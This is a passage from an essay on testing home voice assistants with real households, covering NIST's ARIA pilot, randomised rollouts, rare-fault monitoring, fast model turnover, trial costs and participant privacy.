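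The pilot's rules also excluded changes over time. The draft *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) allowed an application to learn about a tester only within one session, and required that NIST be able to reset it afterwards. This makes comparisons fairer, since every tester starts with the same system, but it rules out an assistant that remembers last month's preferences. Schwartz and colleagues call long-term modelling of users important for future evaluations, though beyond the scope of ARIA.

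Adding people changed the results even in these short sessions. In their pilot report, Amironesei and colleagues give example risk scores out of 10, where higher is worse. One meal planner scored 6.30 with fixed prompts but 2.80 with field testers, while a television application scored 2.29 with fixed prompts and 4.29 with field testers. The fixed prompts for the meal planner included a request for burgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", which may explain part of its poor score. These are only examples from a small pilot, but they are a good reason not to substitute fixed prompts for testing with people.

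NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations on 18 September 2026. It also invited comments on a separate draft framework, TEVV-Athlon, from 7 August to 6 October (NIST, 2026). UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, describes the framework as a four-stage method for designing tests around the risks of a particular system. A company could apply such a method to home assistants, but it doesn't have to pass ARIA before releasing one. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that the programme does not certify products.

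Companies already release assistants in stages, as Amazon did with Alexa+ and OpenAI with Dots. This can reveal faults and keep servers from being overloaded. But because people choose to join early, comparing them with those who wait doesn't show which differences the new version caused.

A company could turn early access into a randomised trial at little extra cost. If 100,000 people apply and there is room for 50,000, it can choose them by lottery and give the rest access three months later. Everyone in both groups wanted the new version, so the comparison is fair, although it applies only to people keen on new products. The company could also roll out automatic upgrades to homes in random order, which would include less enthusiastic customers. It would still have to ask people about problems that don't appear in the logs.

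Companies still need to monitor assistants after release because some faults are too rare for any trial to catch reliably. If a fault affects one home in 100,000, a trial needs about 300,000 homes for a 95% chance of including at least one affected home. People will report a speaker that makes strange noises, as they did when Alexa repeated "la", but they can't report a wrong heating schedule that they don't know about. To find such faults, the company would need to visit or call a random sample of customers and compare their actual settings with what they believe the settings are.

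### Models that change faster than trials

The main objection to long trials is that developers replace language models within weeks or months. If a company changes its model every eight weeks, a six-month trial will end after three replacements, and its results will apply to a version no longer on sale. If the company waits for the results before each release, its customers will meanwhile use an older and perhaps worse assistant. For example, the five-year-old boy whose pauses confused the old Alexa would have had to wait for a version that understood him.

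A standing panel partly solves this problem. Its households have already agreed to take part, and their equipment is installed, so researchers can give a new version to a random half of them within days. This saves months of recruitment, but researchers still have to wait six months to see how people use the new version by then. Households that have tested several versions also carry over habits from one to the next, so their reactions to the latest version partly depend on the earlier ones.

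The panel could instead test how often to update the assistant. One group would get each new version as soon as it was released, and the other would get updates only twice a year, apart from security fixes. If more households in the first group stopped using the assistant, one reason could be that commands they had learned kept changing. The result would still be useful after every version in the trial had been replaced, because the company would have to decide how often to update the next one.

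Another reply is to use early indicators, measures from the first few weeks that predict later outcomes. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot after the first week were much more likely to be dependent at the end. A company could use such a measure to decide which customers to check on, but it might not predict whether a new version will make more people dependent. A new version could raise everyone's dependence in the third week without changing the first week's scores.

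To test an indicator for this second purpose, researchers need past trials in which they know both the early and the late results. Suppose that in three earlier comparisons, the version with fewer failed requests in week two also had fewer abandonments after six months. An indicator with no predictive value would be right all three times by luck in one case out of eight, and right five times out of five in about 3% of cases. Researchers therefore have to run several long trials before short ones can replace them. Even then, an indicator that worked for timers and music may fail when assistants start to spend money.

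Trials would do better to test features that are likely to outlast any one model. For example, half the households could get a weekly list of everything the assistant did without being asked and any tasks it had stopped doing. After six months, researchers would check how many wrong settings and forgotten tasks each group had missed. The result would depend largely on whether people read the list, which is probably less likely to change with the next model than the error rate.

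The weekly list's effect could still change with a newer model, since people may stop reading a list that never contains a mistake. Researchers can check this by varying both the list and the model, much as Fang and colleagues varied both the voice and the topic. Half of the 580 households would get the list, and half of each group would get the newer model. All 580 would then count towards both comparisons, list against no list and newer model against older. Detecting a difference in the list's effect between the two models would take about four times as many homes as detecting a difference of the same size in either comparison.

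The objection is therefore convincing for claims about a particular version's accuracy, which short tests can measure anyway, but much less so for questions about what people check, who controls the speaker and why people give up. Trials can also be longer when more is at stake. A company could release a better way to choose music after a week of testing, but hold back a new way to make payments or manage medicine reminders until households had used it for months.

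### Cost, privacy and who bears the risk

Published studies allow a rough estimate of the cost. At the rates Mahmood and Huang report for their 15 installations, 580 homes would require about $19,000 for travel and 1,740 hours of work, most of a year for one person. Paying one resident in each home $100 every four weeks, as in Fang and colleagues' trial, would add about $377,000 over six months. Equipment, analysis and interviews with other residents would cost extra. Mailing the speakers, as Mahmood and Huang suggest, would save on travel.

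A large manufacturer can afford this, but most university teams can't. Long and colleagues call for closer cooperation between universities and companies, which have different schedules and goals. Several manufacturers could share a panel. A company that pays for a trial may prefer not to publish a bad result, so an outside group should have the right to publish whatever it finds. Registering the questions and planned analysis in advance, as Fang and colleagues did, also makes it easier for others to notice missing results.

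Privacy is harder to protect in a trial than in ordinary use, because researchers combine logs and audio with private interviews. They might learn that a teenager asks the assistant about something the parents don't know about. They must not share one resident's answers with another, even the account owner. In the MIT trial, OpenAI removed personal details from conversations before sharing them with the university. A home trial would be safer if the outside group collected the audio and interviews and gave the company only results that don't identify anyone.

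Without a trial, the faults of a new version reach everyone at once, including people who never agreed to test anything. In a trial, the participating households face those faults first, mostly for the benefit of later customers, so they should be able to return to the old version at any time, and the company should refund mistaken purchases. Anyone who relies on medicine reminders needs a second reminder that doesn't depend on the assistant. The assistant's mistakes can also harm visitors and people who receive its messages, whom the household's consent doesn't cover.

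The end of a trial can do harm too. One of Mahmood and Huang's participants had nobody else to say good morning to and had come to enjoy greeting Alexa. Everyone in that study could keep the speaker or take its value in cash, and all but three kept it. A company that tests a new version for six months should likewise let people keep it, or at least tell them before they start that they will have to give it up.
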